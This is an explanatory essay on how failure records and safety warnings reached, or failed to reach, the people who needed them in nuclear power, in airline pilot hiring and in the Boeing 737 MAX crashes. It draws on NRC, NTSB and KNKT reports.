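The second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97% power when, at about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut down within seconds, and the valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

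The emergency pumps started two minutes later. Operators saw the level in the pressuriser rising, and within five minutes of the start of the accident they had turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other. A reactor that has been running near full power still produces a great deal of heat after it shuts down, and the remaining water boiled away until the top of the core was uncovered. Nobody closed the second valve for more than two hours. The President's Commission found that even after supervisors took charge, they were slow to recognise how badly the core was damaged. Little radioactivity escaped, but engineers who examined the reactor years later found that about half of the core had melted.

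The President's Commission also judged that the plant's written procedures for a loss of cooling water and for running the pressuriser were inadequate and could have led operators to do the wrong thing. Dunn's rule, to leave the pumps running until the water was well below its boiling point, would have filled that gap. Operators could have followed it without knowing that the valve was open or having heard of Davis-Besse. In April 1979, within days of the accident, the NRC sent plants with B&W reactors a similar rule, with a margin of 50°F (28°C).

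That rule would probably have prevented the meltdown if B&W had sent it out in 1978 and the utility had trained its crews to follow it. Forwarding Kelly's memo to the plant without comment would have helped much less. The crew might have read that a valve had stuck at a reactor running at low power, causing no damage, and concluded that the operators there had coped. The managers who put crews in charge of the reactor needed someone to turn the earlier failure into an instruction.

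### What the industry and the regulator built

In December 1979 the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. INPO also ran a system for sharing operating experience, the industry's term for lessons from events at one plant that staff pass on to others. The system was called the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. According to INPO's *SEE-IN Program Description*, its staff screened reports of events, analysed what action the important ones called for, investigated some of them on site, and sent out the results. Each utility handled what it received through its own programme.

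The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data, and in October 1980 it published NUREG-0737, a list of requirements that followed from the accident. Item I.C.5 dealt with getting operating experience to plant staff. Ader, Barker and colleagues (2003), in *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report*, an NRC review of these arrangements, reproduce its text. Each utility had to write procedures that would:

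1. make clear who reviews operating experience, who passes it to operators and other staff, and who puts it into training;
2. set out the steps for turning a recommendation into a change at the plant, such as a new procedure;
3. identify which staff receive which kinds of information, or relate the information to their jobs in some other way;
4. make sure that staff know and understand anything too important to wait for the next training course;
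5. keep staff from routinely receiving so much unimportant information that it hides what matters or makes them worse at their jobs;
6. keep conflicting information from operators until someone has resolved the conflict;
7. check through periodic internal audits that all this works.

The first two requirements address what went wrong at B&W, where nobody was clearly responsible for turning Dunn's recommendation into an instruction. But the sixth sets no time limit for resolving a conflict, and Hallman's department held back Dunn's rule because it conflicted with existing advice. A careful manager could have complied with the sixth requirement and still been waiting for a resolution when the accident happened in March 1979.

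Item I.C.5 applied to utilities, not manufacturers. A utility's review group can assess only the information it receives, and nobody had sent Dunn's memo to any utility. A separate regulation requires suppliers to report safety defects to the NRC, but B&W's staff would first have had to agree that their advice to operators was a defect.

The legal force of the item varied from plant to plant. Of the 104 power reactors that held US licences in 2003, about half had been licensed before the accident, and the NRC sent each of these an individual order. Most of the later plants got no order, and their safety reports instead described how they dealt with the requirements. Other regulations covered less. The rule on event reports, for example, required a utility to mention earlier similar events only if they had happened at the same plant and it knew of them, so Three Mile Island's owner could have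 reported a stuck valve without mentioning Davis-Besse.

### Too many warnings

The fifth requirement addresses the volume of notices, which grew because of the reforms. After the accident, the NRC notified plants of events sooner and lowered the threshold for sharing them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. It has since issued thousands of notices. Reading them all leaves an operator less time to run a reactor, but an operator who skims them may miss the one about a valve like his own.

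The industry responded by screening reports centrally. In 1982 the NRC accepted participation in SEE-IN as a way for utilities to meet part of item I.C.5, so each plant could concentrate on events INPO had already selected. Suppose plants file 2,000 reports a year, ten of which matter to a given plant. If INPO's screeners catch nine of the ten and also pass on 5% of the rest, the plant receives about 108 reports a year, or two a week, which its staff can reasonably be expected to read. One in twelve of those reports matters, compared with one in 200 before screening.

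When the central screeners miss a report, every plant that relies on them misses it too. If each plant did its own screening, different plants would probably miss different reports, and staff at one plant who noticed the danger could warn the others.

The result then depends on how the screeners decide what is significant. If they had graded the 1977 event at Davis-Besse by its consequences, they would have ranked it low, since the reactor was at 9% power when the valve stuck and no fuel was damaged. Dunn saw its importance because he asked what would have happened at full power. Answering that question takes an engineer's time, which is probably why screeners can't ask it of every report.

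### Davis-Besse again, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped sideways. They found a cavity in the steel beside it. Acid had eaten through the lid's 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The lining had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor, which it was not designed to do.

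The acid came from the cooling water. Operators add boric acid to it to help control the nuclear reaction, and when water leaks through a crack and turns to steam, it leaves the acid behind. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), the industry had been reporting corrosion from such leaks for more than 30 years. French engineers had found a cracked nozzle of this kind at the Bugey plant in 1991. In 1993 the American industry concluded that if a leaking nozzle was corroding the lid, workers would notice the acid deposits on their inspection rounds long before the lid became dangerously thin, and the NRC agreed.

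So some people had imagined this failure. But *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary by the US Energy Department, notes that the discovery surprised the NRC and the industry, and that corrosion of a reactor lid had occurred only twice before, both times in 1987. With two cases in 15 years, people had some reason to think the danger was remote.

The experimental results were a stronger reason for concern. Tests that reproduced nozzle leaks showed that acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, at leak rates too small for the plants' instruments to measure. Some people at the NRC knew about these tests, but most did not. At four inches a year, acid would go through the lid at Davis-Besse in about 20 months. The plant stopped to refuel in April 2000 and did not stop again until February 2002, 22 months later. In principle, corrosion from a leak that began just after one inspection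 could have reached the lining before the next, so the 1993 assurance depended on corrosion being slower than the tests had shown.

Boric acid had badly corroded a valve at Davis-Besse itself in 1998, and Ader and colleagues note that the lessons from that incident should have led staff to find the leaking nozzles sooner. The plant had not carried out measures that the NRC called for in a 1988 letter on this type of corrosion, and the NRC had not checked whether it had.

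The managers who kept Davis-Besse running in the winter of 2001 also had recent, specific warnings. That spring, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found severe cracks running around several nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. The NRC told plants at high risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, every plant with a B&W reactor except Davis-Besse had found cracked nozzles. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the spring refuelling stop to inspect. The NRC began drafting an order to shut the reactor down, but after receiving more information from the company, it let the reactor run until 16 February with some extra precautions. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC in those exchanges, and paid $28 million.

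In 1977 and 1978 the manufacturer and the regulator never passed the warning on. In 2001 Davis-Besse and the NRC both knew what had happened at the other reactors, but the NRC still allowed the plant to run for nearly seven more weeks. The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The first reason it gave was that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to review, assess and follow up relevant operating experience.

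The system built after Three Mile Island also helped. Workers looked at the nozzles in 2002 because the NRC had told every plant about the cracks at Oconee. Without that notice, they might have found the cavity later, or the lining might have burst first.

### How the repair wore out

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. One of the recommendations led to the review by Ader and colleagues, who interviewed NRC staff about how the agency used operating experience. In 1999 the NRC had abolished the office it set up after Three Mile Island and divided its work between two others, without assigning anyone to coordinate it. The agency had plenty of data, but staff found much of it hard to reach, and few people were studying it for lessons. The NRC often closed follow-up items without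 confirming that the plants had fixed the problems.

Regional inspectors told the reviewers that they reported problems at their plants to headquarters and expected staff there to recognise the ones that might affect other plants. Some interviewees had never heard of the programme for handling such problems.

The two reviews disagreed about whether Davis-Besse should have reviewed other plants' event reports itself. The 2002 task force criticised the plant for leaving them out of its own reviews, an omission that might explain why its staff knew so little about industry trends. Ader and colleagues replied that the NRC had approved this approach in 1982, when it endorsed SEE-IN. They thought a core of experienced screeners at INPO probably did the job better than each plant would, and they considered the existing requirements acceptable. They were relying on judgement, because they had checked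 whether a sample of plants had the requirements in place but had not measured whether operators there knew what had gone wrong elsewhere.

The NRC did tighten its inspections. Inspectors choosing which problems to examine at a plant now had to include some that the plant had learned about from outside. For some problems that worsen with age, such as deposits of boric acid, they had to look back at least five years. A separate inspection procedure, NRC (2005), covers item I.C.5 itself and allows about 12 hours per reactor site. In a later office instruction, the NRC assigns a named branch to run its operating experience programme.

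Twelve hours is enough to read a plant's procedures and follow a few notices through its files. Ader and colleagues also suggested testing the NRC's own programme more directly by asking its staff which lessons from past events applied to their jobs.

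## Airline pilots: training failures unknown to the next employer

For many years, US airlines relied on pilots applying for jobs to list their own past employers and their failures in tests and training. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The captain had failed three government flight tests before Colgan hired him but had told the company about only one. On 23 February 2019, Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon, dived into a bay near Houston, killing the three people aboard. The first officer, who was flying, had left off his job application two airlines where he had not finished training.

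The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest accounts in *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), on Colgan, and *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), on Atlas. In both cases, its investigators put together a training history that no employer had seen in full.

### What the 1996 Act required

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates and records a notice of disapproval when someone fails the test for one. Airlines keep the results of their own training and regular checks.

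In 1994 a commuter aircraft crashed at Morrisville, North Carolina. The airline's managers had not known critical facts about the captain's performance. In 1995 the NTSB proposed that airlines send standardised training results to the FAA, and that other airlines consult them, with the applicant's permission, before hiring. Congress instead passed the Pilot Records Improvement Act of 1996, which left the records where they were and required each new employer to request them. The FAA argued that the Act removed the need for a central store of records, and in 1997 the NTSB accepted this.

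Before putting a pilot into service, the new employer had to obtain and review the last five years of records from previous employers and some FAA records, and check for suspended driving licences. In *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*, the NTSB told the Senate that the Act did not require airlines to obtain the FAA's records of failed flight tests. An airline could also request records only from employers it knew about, usually because the applicant had named them. It could hire a pilot before reading the records, because the review only had to be finished before the pilot entered service.

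### What Colgan could have found out

In October 1991, the captain of Flight 3407 failed the test for his instrument rating, which a pilot needs to fly in cloud. He failed the test for a commercial single-engine certificate in May 2002 and the test for a commercial multi-engine certificate in the spring of 2004. In the 2004 test, he flew so few manoeuvres properly that he had to repeat all of it. He passed each test on the second attempt, within six weeks of failing it. On his 2005 application to Colgan, he answered yes to a question about whether he had ever failed a proficiency check or an FAA flight test, but described only the 1991 failure.

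Colgan could have learned of the other two by having him sign a consent form and sending it to the FAA. The FAA did not spell out this option in its guidance until November 2007, two years after Colgan hired him, but airlines had always had it. Hardly any seem to have used it. The FAA official who ran the records programme testified that only one or two airlines had contacted him for such information. Colgan did not ask for the first officer's consent either when it hired her in January 2008, after the guidance came out.

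The captain's previous airline, Gulfstream International, had more revealing records. He had passed every stage of its training, but instructors had twice graded him unsatisfactory at handling an approaching stall, when the wings are about to lose lift. Their notes included "airspeed 10 knots below Vref" (the reference speed for landing) and repeated deviations of 200 to 300 feet from the correct altitude. The NTSB thought these records should have raised concerns about a scheduled airline employing him.

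A Colgan vice-president testified that the company would have dismissed the captain had it known that his answer was incomplete. This would have been a dismissal for concealing the failures, so the testimony does not establish whether Colgan would have hired an applicant who admitted all three. By the time of the investigation, the company no longer considered applicants with more than one failed test.

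On the night of the accident, the crew let the aircraft slow down until the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, vibrated the controls. The captain pulled back on the controls, and the aircraft stalled. The NTSB determined that his response to the warning was the probable cause of the accident. It also found that Colgan had not used all the available information about either pilot, and that nobody had adequately dealt with the captain's weak aircraft control. It did not list his hiring or his records among the contributing factors.

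His more recent results were better than his stall training at Gulfstream, which now looks like an obvious warning. He passed Colgan's checks in April and September 2008, and the examiner who tested him on the Q400, the type that crashed, called his simulator flying "well above average". Colgan's simulator training had also left out the switch setting that made the stick shaker activate at a higher speed than usual on the night of the crash. The NTSB thought this might help explain why the warning startled him.

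### What his managers did with their own records

Colgan also had records of the captain's failures in its own files. He had to repeat part of his first check there in October 2005. A year later he failed a routine check in five areas, including landings and general judgement, and in October 2007 he failed his first attempt to qualify as a captain. Colgan didn't need a former employer to send these results or the captain to disclose them on a form.

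The failures Colgan knew about still had little effect. The chief pilot knew about the 2007 failure and told the captain that his next check needed to be "right on". The chief pilot later approved him for the Q400, and told the NTSB that nothing significant in the captain's record would have prevented the move. The director of flight standards had not tracked the captain's performance. Colgan retrained pilots on whatever they had failed and usually did no more once they passed. It had no formal programme for pilots who kept having trouble, although the FAA had recommended one to airlines in October 2006. The FAA inspector responsible for Colgan had not heard of the recommendation.

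Colgan had also thrown away much of the detail. Staff destroyed the paper records after entering the results in a computer system. The system kept a basic description of each event and a brief note of what the pilot had done unsatisfactorily, but not the grades for individual manoeuvres or the instructors' comments. A manager who wanted to know more had to ask the instructor, and some instructors no longer remembered. Even the dates of the 2007 failure and retest differed between Colgan's records and the FAA's, and the examiner's recollection did not match Colgan's records.

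Assigning a pilot to a flight is a separate decision from hiring or promoting one. After a crash at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994, the NTSB criticised an airline for not properly considering the consequences of pairing a newly promoted captain with a first officer who was new to airline flying. At Colgan, pilots bid for trips, so their preferences partly determined who flew together. The captain of Flight 3407 had flown the Q400 for just over two months, while the first officer had 774 hours on it. Anyone who compared only their hours on the type would have thought the pairing sensible. Pilots can read an aircraft's technical log before a flight, but they have no equivalent record for the pilot they are flying with.

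In October 2009 the FAA reported that only 6 of 27 regional airlines had remedial programmes of the kind it recommended. In January 2010 it announced that every airline had developed one. The NTSB had not established how well these programmes worked, and repeated its call to make them mandatory.

### How Atlas screened its first officer

Atlas hired the first officer of Flight 3591 on 3 July 2017. The NTSB later reconstructed his career:

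| Employer | What happened | On his application? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Turks and Caicos, 2008–2010 | Flew until the airline laid him off | Yes |
| CommutAir, 2011 | Resigned without finishing initial training | No |
| Air Wisconsin, 2012 | Resigned without finishing initial training | No |
| Charter Air Transport, 2013–2014 | No training difficulty listed | Yes |
| Trans States, 2014 | Failed an oral exam, a flight test and a check on a working flight | Yes, but he mentioned only the flight test |
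| Mesa, 2015–2017 | Tried to become a captain and failed | Yes, but without the failure |

The pilot explained the gaps in his work history as time spent in college, laid off, or working as a freelance estate agent. He had no legal duty to list CommutAir, which fell outside the Act's five-year window, but Air Wisconsin fell just inside it because he had left in August 2012. The NTSB concluded that he had deliberately hidden his history. Atlas's head of human resources told investigators that the company checked applications against interviews and background records, but that "it's hard to catch someone who's deliberately trying to deceive you".

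Mesa's records reached Atlas. They contained nine entries dated 12 May 2017, each recording that the pilot was "returning to FO" (first officer). An experienced training manager would probably have understood that he had failed to become a captain on an aircraft he had flown for two years. But Atlas paid an outside agent to collect the records, and expected the agent and its own human resources staff to pass anything worrying to the director of training. They lacked the expertise to recognise a failure when no entry used that word, so the director of training never heard about it.

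The agent also obtained the records late, on 11 August, more than five weeks after Atlas had hired the pilot and a day after he had started training in the full simulator. Both interview panels had rated him "highly recommended".

Instructors at Mesa remembered much more than those nine entries showed. One said that when something unexpected happened in the simulator, the first officer became very anxious and pushed buttons without thinking about what they did. Another said his flying was among the worst he had seen. The NTSB interviewed them after the crash, so hindsight could have affected their memories. But an instructor at Air Wisconsin also said the first officer had reacted oddly to a simulated emergency, moving the controls abruptly, setting off warnings, then stopping and turning round to look at the instructor.

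### Atlas's own warning

Atlas soon had its own record of the first officer's failures. He needed extra teaching before his oral exam and again before the full simulator, where his training partner complained of being held back. Atlas restarted his simulator sessions, and a hurricane then interrupted them for about two weeks. On 22 September 2017 he failed his Boeing 767 flight test. The examiner said that when the first officer realised he needed to act, he often did the wrong thing, such as pushing the wrong button. He passed four days later, after more training.

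The fleet captain, who managed training on the 767, then had to decide whether to put the first officer in Atlas's proficiency watch programme. The programme involved at least six months of monitoring, an extra training session and further checks. Atlas had put the captain of Flight 3591 in it in 2015 after a milder setback, but since April 2016 a single failure no longer put a pilot in it automatically. The fleet captain thought the hurricane, family problems, and nerves because an FAA inspector had watched the test were good excuses. He decided to monitor the first officer's early flights instead.

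Each excuse was reasonable for a pilot who had struggled once, but would have been much less convincing for one who had already failed to finish training at two airlines and to become a captain at a third. The missing records therefore also mattered after hiring, when the fleet captain was deciding how closely to watch the pilot.

The early flights were not much of a test. The first officer flew 53 hours with an Atlas examiner, more than twice the legal minimum, but much of this was on long overseas trips, and the total included only eight landings. He had no difficulty then or in his later checks. The NTSB noted that he could carry out well-rehearsed procedures, given enough practice, but became overwhelmed when something unexpected happened. The watch programme might only have given him more checks to pass, whereas the fleet captain would have known what to test after reading the comments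 of the first officer's earlier instructors.

On the day of the accident, the aircraft was descending through light turbulence when the first officer's wrist or watch probably touched a switch that pilots use to abandon a landing and climb. The engines sped up. Without a view of the horizon, acceleration can feel like the nose rising, and he pushed the nose down. He called out that the aircraft was stalling, but no stall warning had activated. The captain was busy with the radio and the flight computer and reacted too late. The aircraft hit the ground 32 seconds after the switch was touched.

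### The Pilot Records Database

In 2010, the year after the Colgan crash, Congress ordered the FAA to build an electronic database of pilot records. The FAA had not done so by 2016, and Congress set a deadline of 30 April 2017, which the FAA missed. Atlas hired the first officer nine weeks after that deadline. In 2020 the database still held only the FAA's own records, and airlines could choose whether to use it.

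The NTSB listed the FAA's delay in completing the pilot records database as a contributing factor in the Atlas crash. In *FAA Delays On Pilot Records Database Faulted In Atlas Air Accident*, Broderick called this an unusual step. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the FAA had been "dragging their feet through quicksand", according to FreightWaves' *Investigators blame pilot error for 2019 Atlas Air crash*. Claims Journal's *Safety Board Cites Cockpit Crew Failures in Atlas Air Fatal Crash* (2020) reports that board members said a finished database could have prevented the crash.

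The NTSB was more cautious, concluding that the database would have given employers relevant information but that nobody knows how that information would have affected Atlas's decisions. There is some reason to think Atlas would have turned the pilot down. It received 1,200 to 1,400 applications a year, and its director of training thought that hiding a previous employer could be grounds for dismissal. But Atlas had Mesa's record and missed what it meant.

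In March 2020, the FAA proposed rules that would require airlines, charter companies, air tour operators and some other employers to report training results, resignations and dismissals. A pilot's record would begin on the first day of company training, so someone who dropped out, as the first officer did twice, would still have a record. Employers could search by the pilot's certificate number instead of depending on the applicant to name every past employer.

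The FAA published the final rule in June 2021 and phased it in, with the last deadline for older records in September 2024. A prospective employer can see a pilot's records only with the pilot's consent, and the pilot can ask for corrections. The FAA keeps the records for the pilot's lifetime. The phase-in matters to the NTSB's conclusion about Atlas because a database that opened in April 2017 would have helped only if airlines had already entered their records from 2011 and 2012.

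### Privacy and fairness

When the NTSB proposed a central store of pilot records in 1995, it asked for privacy protections, the applicant's permission, and enough access for applicants to check their records for accuracy. Requiring permission does little to protect a pilot who needs the job, since an airline is unlikely to hire one who refuses. The right to see and correct the record probably protects applicants better.

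Counting old failures can also be unfair to a pilot who has since improved. The NTSB considered the Colgan captain's 1991 failure not especially significant, because he had only 125 hours of flying at the time. Failures are also common. In 2008, 28.5% of applicants for a first commercial certificate failed the test, as did 10.3% of those seeking an additional rating and 9.4% of those adding a rating to a commercial certificate. If the captain had faced those odds independently on his first three tests, his chance of failing all three would have been about 1 in 360. That is unusual enough to justify a closer look, but among many thousands of pilots, some will have such a record through bad luck. The NTSB was concerned that he was still failing first attempts as he gained experience. A five-year window protects pilots from old failures, but it can hide that kind of pattern.

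The evidence that failed tests predict accidents is thin. An FAA study in 2004 found a "very low" correlation between failed flight tests and enforcement actions. The NTSB once describes this result as being about accidents and incidents, but an enforcement action punishes a breach of the rules, which is not the same as flying badly. The NTSB also lists ten accidents from 1987 to 2017 involving crew members with several past training failures, but it does not say how many pilots with similar histories never crashed. There must be a great many, because almost 4,800 pilots failed three or more tests in the decade to October 2005 alone. In its Atlas report, the NTSB recommended that airlines pool anonymous data on applicants and their later performance, which would let researchers find out which parts of a pilot's history matter.

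The FAA has also worried about how records change the behaviour of the people who write them. In 1998 it argued that putting instructors' subjective opinions in a permanent file could turn training into a punishment, when pilots should be learning from their mistakes. The NTSB was convinced and dropped its request for such records. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB distinguished these opinions from measurements against a standard, such as "airspeed 10 knots below Vref", which an airline can pass on without including what the instructor thought of the pilot. The FAA also objected to a limit on failed tests, because examiners might hesitate to fail a pilot who was close to it.

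Employers can soften a record without lying. Airlines commonly let trainees who are doing badly resign, and the first officer of Flight 3591 left two jobs for "personal reasons" and a third for "career growth". Requiring airlines to report all training, finished or not, partly solves this problem, but the entries can still be vague. After the crash, Atlas began having someone from flight operations read every applicant's records, and the NTSB recommended that other airlines do the same. A pilot who reads "returning to FO" (first officer) in a record can call Mesa and ask why.

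## The Boeing 737 MAX: an aircraft's faults and the crews who flew it next

An airline has to ask former employers for a pilot's records, but an aircraft's faults and repairs are in its technical log, which stays with the aircraft.

Early on 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The night before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their captain left the most dangerous part of it out of the log. The fullest account of both flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned the airlines that flew the MAX. On 10 March 2019, the automatic system that had pushed down the nose of Flight 610 did the same to another MAX,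 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

### How a captain accepts an aircraft

Under Indonesian rules the captain decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly, so the captain is the last person to assign the work before take-off. The rules also require captains to enter every mechanical fault in the log at the end of a flight. An engineer investigates each entry, records the repair and releases the aircraft. The next captain must check the status of each fault from the previous flight.

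A separate document, the minimum equipment list, sets out which items may stay broken for a while. Lion Air's list for the MAX did not include the airspeed indicator or the altimeter, so both had to work before take-off.

The crew who saw a fault, the engineer who repairs it and the captain who flies next all use the same log, often within a few hours. Few failure records reach the people who need them so directly. The weak point is the entry written by the captain who reported the fault, because the engineer usually starts from the symptoms it describes.

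### Seven flights in two days

The Lion Air aircraft's trouble began with a sensor on the left side of its nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls. The aircraft's computers also use the angle to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so a bad sensor can make all three readings wrong.

| Flight (local dates) | What went wrong | What engineers did afterwards |
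|---|---|---|
| 27 October, Tianjin to Manado | Warning flags replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings | Ran a self-test, which passed, and erased the fault message |
| 27 October, Manado to Denpasar | The same | The same |
| 27 October, Denpasar to Lombok and back | No fault reported | – |
| 27 October, Denpasar to Manado | The same flags and two warning lights | Self-test failed; reset circuit breakers; self-test passed |
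| 28 October, Manado to Denpasar | The same, and the automatic throttle disconnected during the take-off run | Replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor |
| 28 October, Denpasar to Jakarta | False stall warning, disagreeing readings, repeated nose-down movements | Flushed air-pressure lines and cleaned a connector |

A wiring fault made the original sensor fail in the cold, so the trouble disappeared on the short, low flights to Lombok. The aircraft's maintenance computer had recorded an out-of-range signal as early as 9 October, but the company that maintained Lion Air's fleet did not check the computer's history for recurring faults. Under Lion Air's manual, a fault was repetitive if it occurred twice in 30 days, while the maintenance company's manual set the threshold at three times. According to KNKT, the log also had no entry for one of the flights on which the flags appeared.

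On the morning of 28 October, the crew in Manado told the engineer that the fault kept coming back and asked him to do more. He had no spare sensor and suggested Denpasar would be a better place for the repair. The crew had flown the aircraft in the day before, so they knew its recent history. They still flew it, and continued after the automatic throttle disconnected during take-off, although the airline's rules required them to turn back.

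The Denpasar engineer kept the aircraft on the ground until a replacement sensor arrived that evening. Another airline had removed the replacement from one of its aircraft in 2017, after similar flags appeared. A repair shop had then most likely calibrated it wrongly, so that it read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer was required to test the sensor after fitting it, but he did not write down the values. Some of the photographs he gave investigators as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing tried the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, the test detected the misalignment.

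### What the captain of Flight 043 wrote down

The captain of the next flight, Lion Air 043 to Jakarta, spoke to the Denpasar engineer before departure and told his crew about the new sensor. His stick shaker began to warn of a stall as the aircraft left the ground, and continued until they landed 96 minutes later. He compared the instruments, realised that his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

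The aircraft then began to push its nose down without a command from the pilots. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat pointed out that they were descending. After several more of these movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the horizontal surface at the tail moves uncommanded. He used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. When he restored power a few minutes later, the nose-down movements resumed, so he cut it again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

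He went on to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights from 2001 to 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

In the log, the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. He did not mention the stick shaker, the nose-down movements or the switches. After landing, the crew put the switches back to normal, which removed a clue that an engineer might have noticed.

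The captain gave the company more detail in an electronic safety report, writing that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". He sent the same text to the duty manager, a pilot who was then in Saudi Arabia and took it for an everyday fault. The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after Flight 610 crashed. KNKT considers that Flight 043 met the legal definition of a serious incident, which the airline was required to report to investigators with minimum delay.

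### What Boeing had left out of the manuals

The system that pushed the nose down was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the stabiliser when the angle of attack was high and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If a pilot corrected the movement but the sensor still read too high, MCAS activated again.

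Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser all the way. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. When it tested pilots in a simulator, it left out the stick shaker and other warnings that a bad sensor would also set off, and it did not consider repeated activations.

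In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that the system worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that they could handle a failure with the existing runaway stabiliser procedure.

This omission probably also affected the log. The captain of Flight 043 could not report a fault in a system he had never heard of, and in his safety report he blamed the speed trim system, of which MCAS was an extension. His log entry listed the faults that had their own message or light. He thought the stick shaker was a side effect of the disagreeing readings. Even without knowing about MCAS, he could have written that the stick shaker had run for the whole flight, and the airline's manual required crews to report stall warnings.

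The MAX was supposed to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On more than 80% of the aircraft, including Lion Air's, the message did not work because the airline had not bought an optional indicator. According to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

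The missing message affected the engineer's repair in Jakarta that night. He followed a repair procedure for the symptoms in the log, skipped a leak test that it required, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. Neither the procedure for airspeed disagreement nor the one for altitude disagreement included a check of the angle-of-attack values, so he could have followed both perfectly without finding the fault. The procedure for angle-of-attack sensor disagreement did include that check, and KNKT thinks the crew would most likely have logged the message if it had appeared.

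### What the crew of Flight 610 could know

By the time the next crew arrived, the log listed the disagreeing readings, the warning light and the sensor replacement, with a repair entered for each. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the pilots discussing maintenance that engineers had postponed, but not the previous flight's faults. If the pilots read about those faults in the log, as they may have, they would have seen instrument problems that engineers considered solved.

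Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 a.m., and the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. He asked the first officer for the steps to follow when airspeed readings are unreliable. The first officer, whose training records mentioned trouble with checklists and aircraft handling, took more than three minutes to find the page. Meanwhile, MCAS kept pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain corrected it about 20 times in five minutes, then handed over control without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer made smaller corrections. Neither pilot used the switches that had saved Flight 043, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over a minute after the handover.

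A complete log entry could have helped in two ways. An engineer who read about a continuous stall warning and a stabiliser that moved by itself would have had good reason to ground the aircraft. If he had released it anyway, the captain would have known that the previous crew had used two switches to stop the nose-down movements. The second benefit is more certain, because engineers had already released this aircraft several times with a fault they knew might return. But it depended on the captain reading the entry and telling the first officer about it.

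### The warning and the estimate

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for pilots, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that made the bulletin's instructions compulsory for US airlines. Both documents, which KNKT appends to its report, explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft push its nose down repeatedly. They listed the signs, including a stick shaker on one side and disagreeing airspeeds, and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and its two switches. They did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a separate message a few days later. MAX crews now had most of the information missing from the log of Flight 043.

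On 3 December the FAA completed an internal analysis, which estimated that there would be 15 more fatal crashes over the next few decades if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Congress released the analysis a year later (Koenig, 2019, *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*). Good Morning America reported that the estimate covered the life of the fleet, about 45 years, and that its purpose was to set a timetable for the fix. The FAA told Roll Call that it had used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots (*FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019).

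If spread evenly, 15 crashes in 45 years would be one every three years, or an 8 or 9% chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the estimate and the crash of Flight 302. The estimate implied a lower chance for those weeks because fewer MAXs were flying then than in later years. That helps explain why the FAA thought it had time to wait for a fix, although even a few per cent is a high chance of losing an airliner.

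The estimate also depended on how well pilots would respond. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. If only nine in ten could, and the number of crashes rose in proportion, the same arithmetic would give 150 crashes and a nearly 60% chance of a crash in those 14 weeks.

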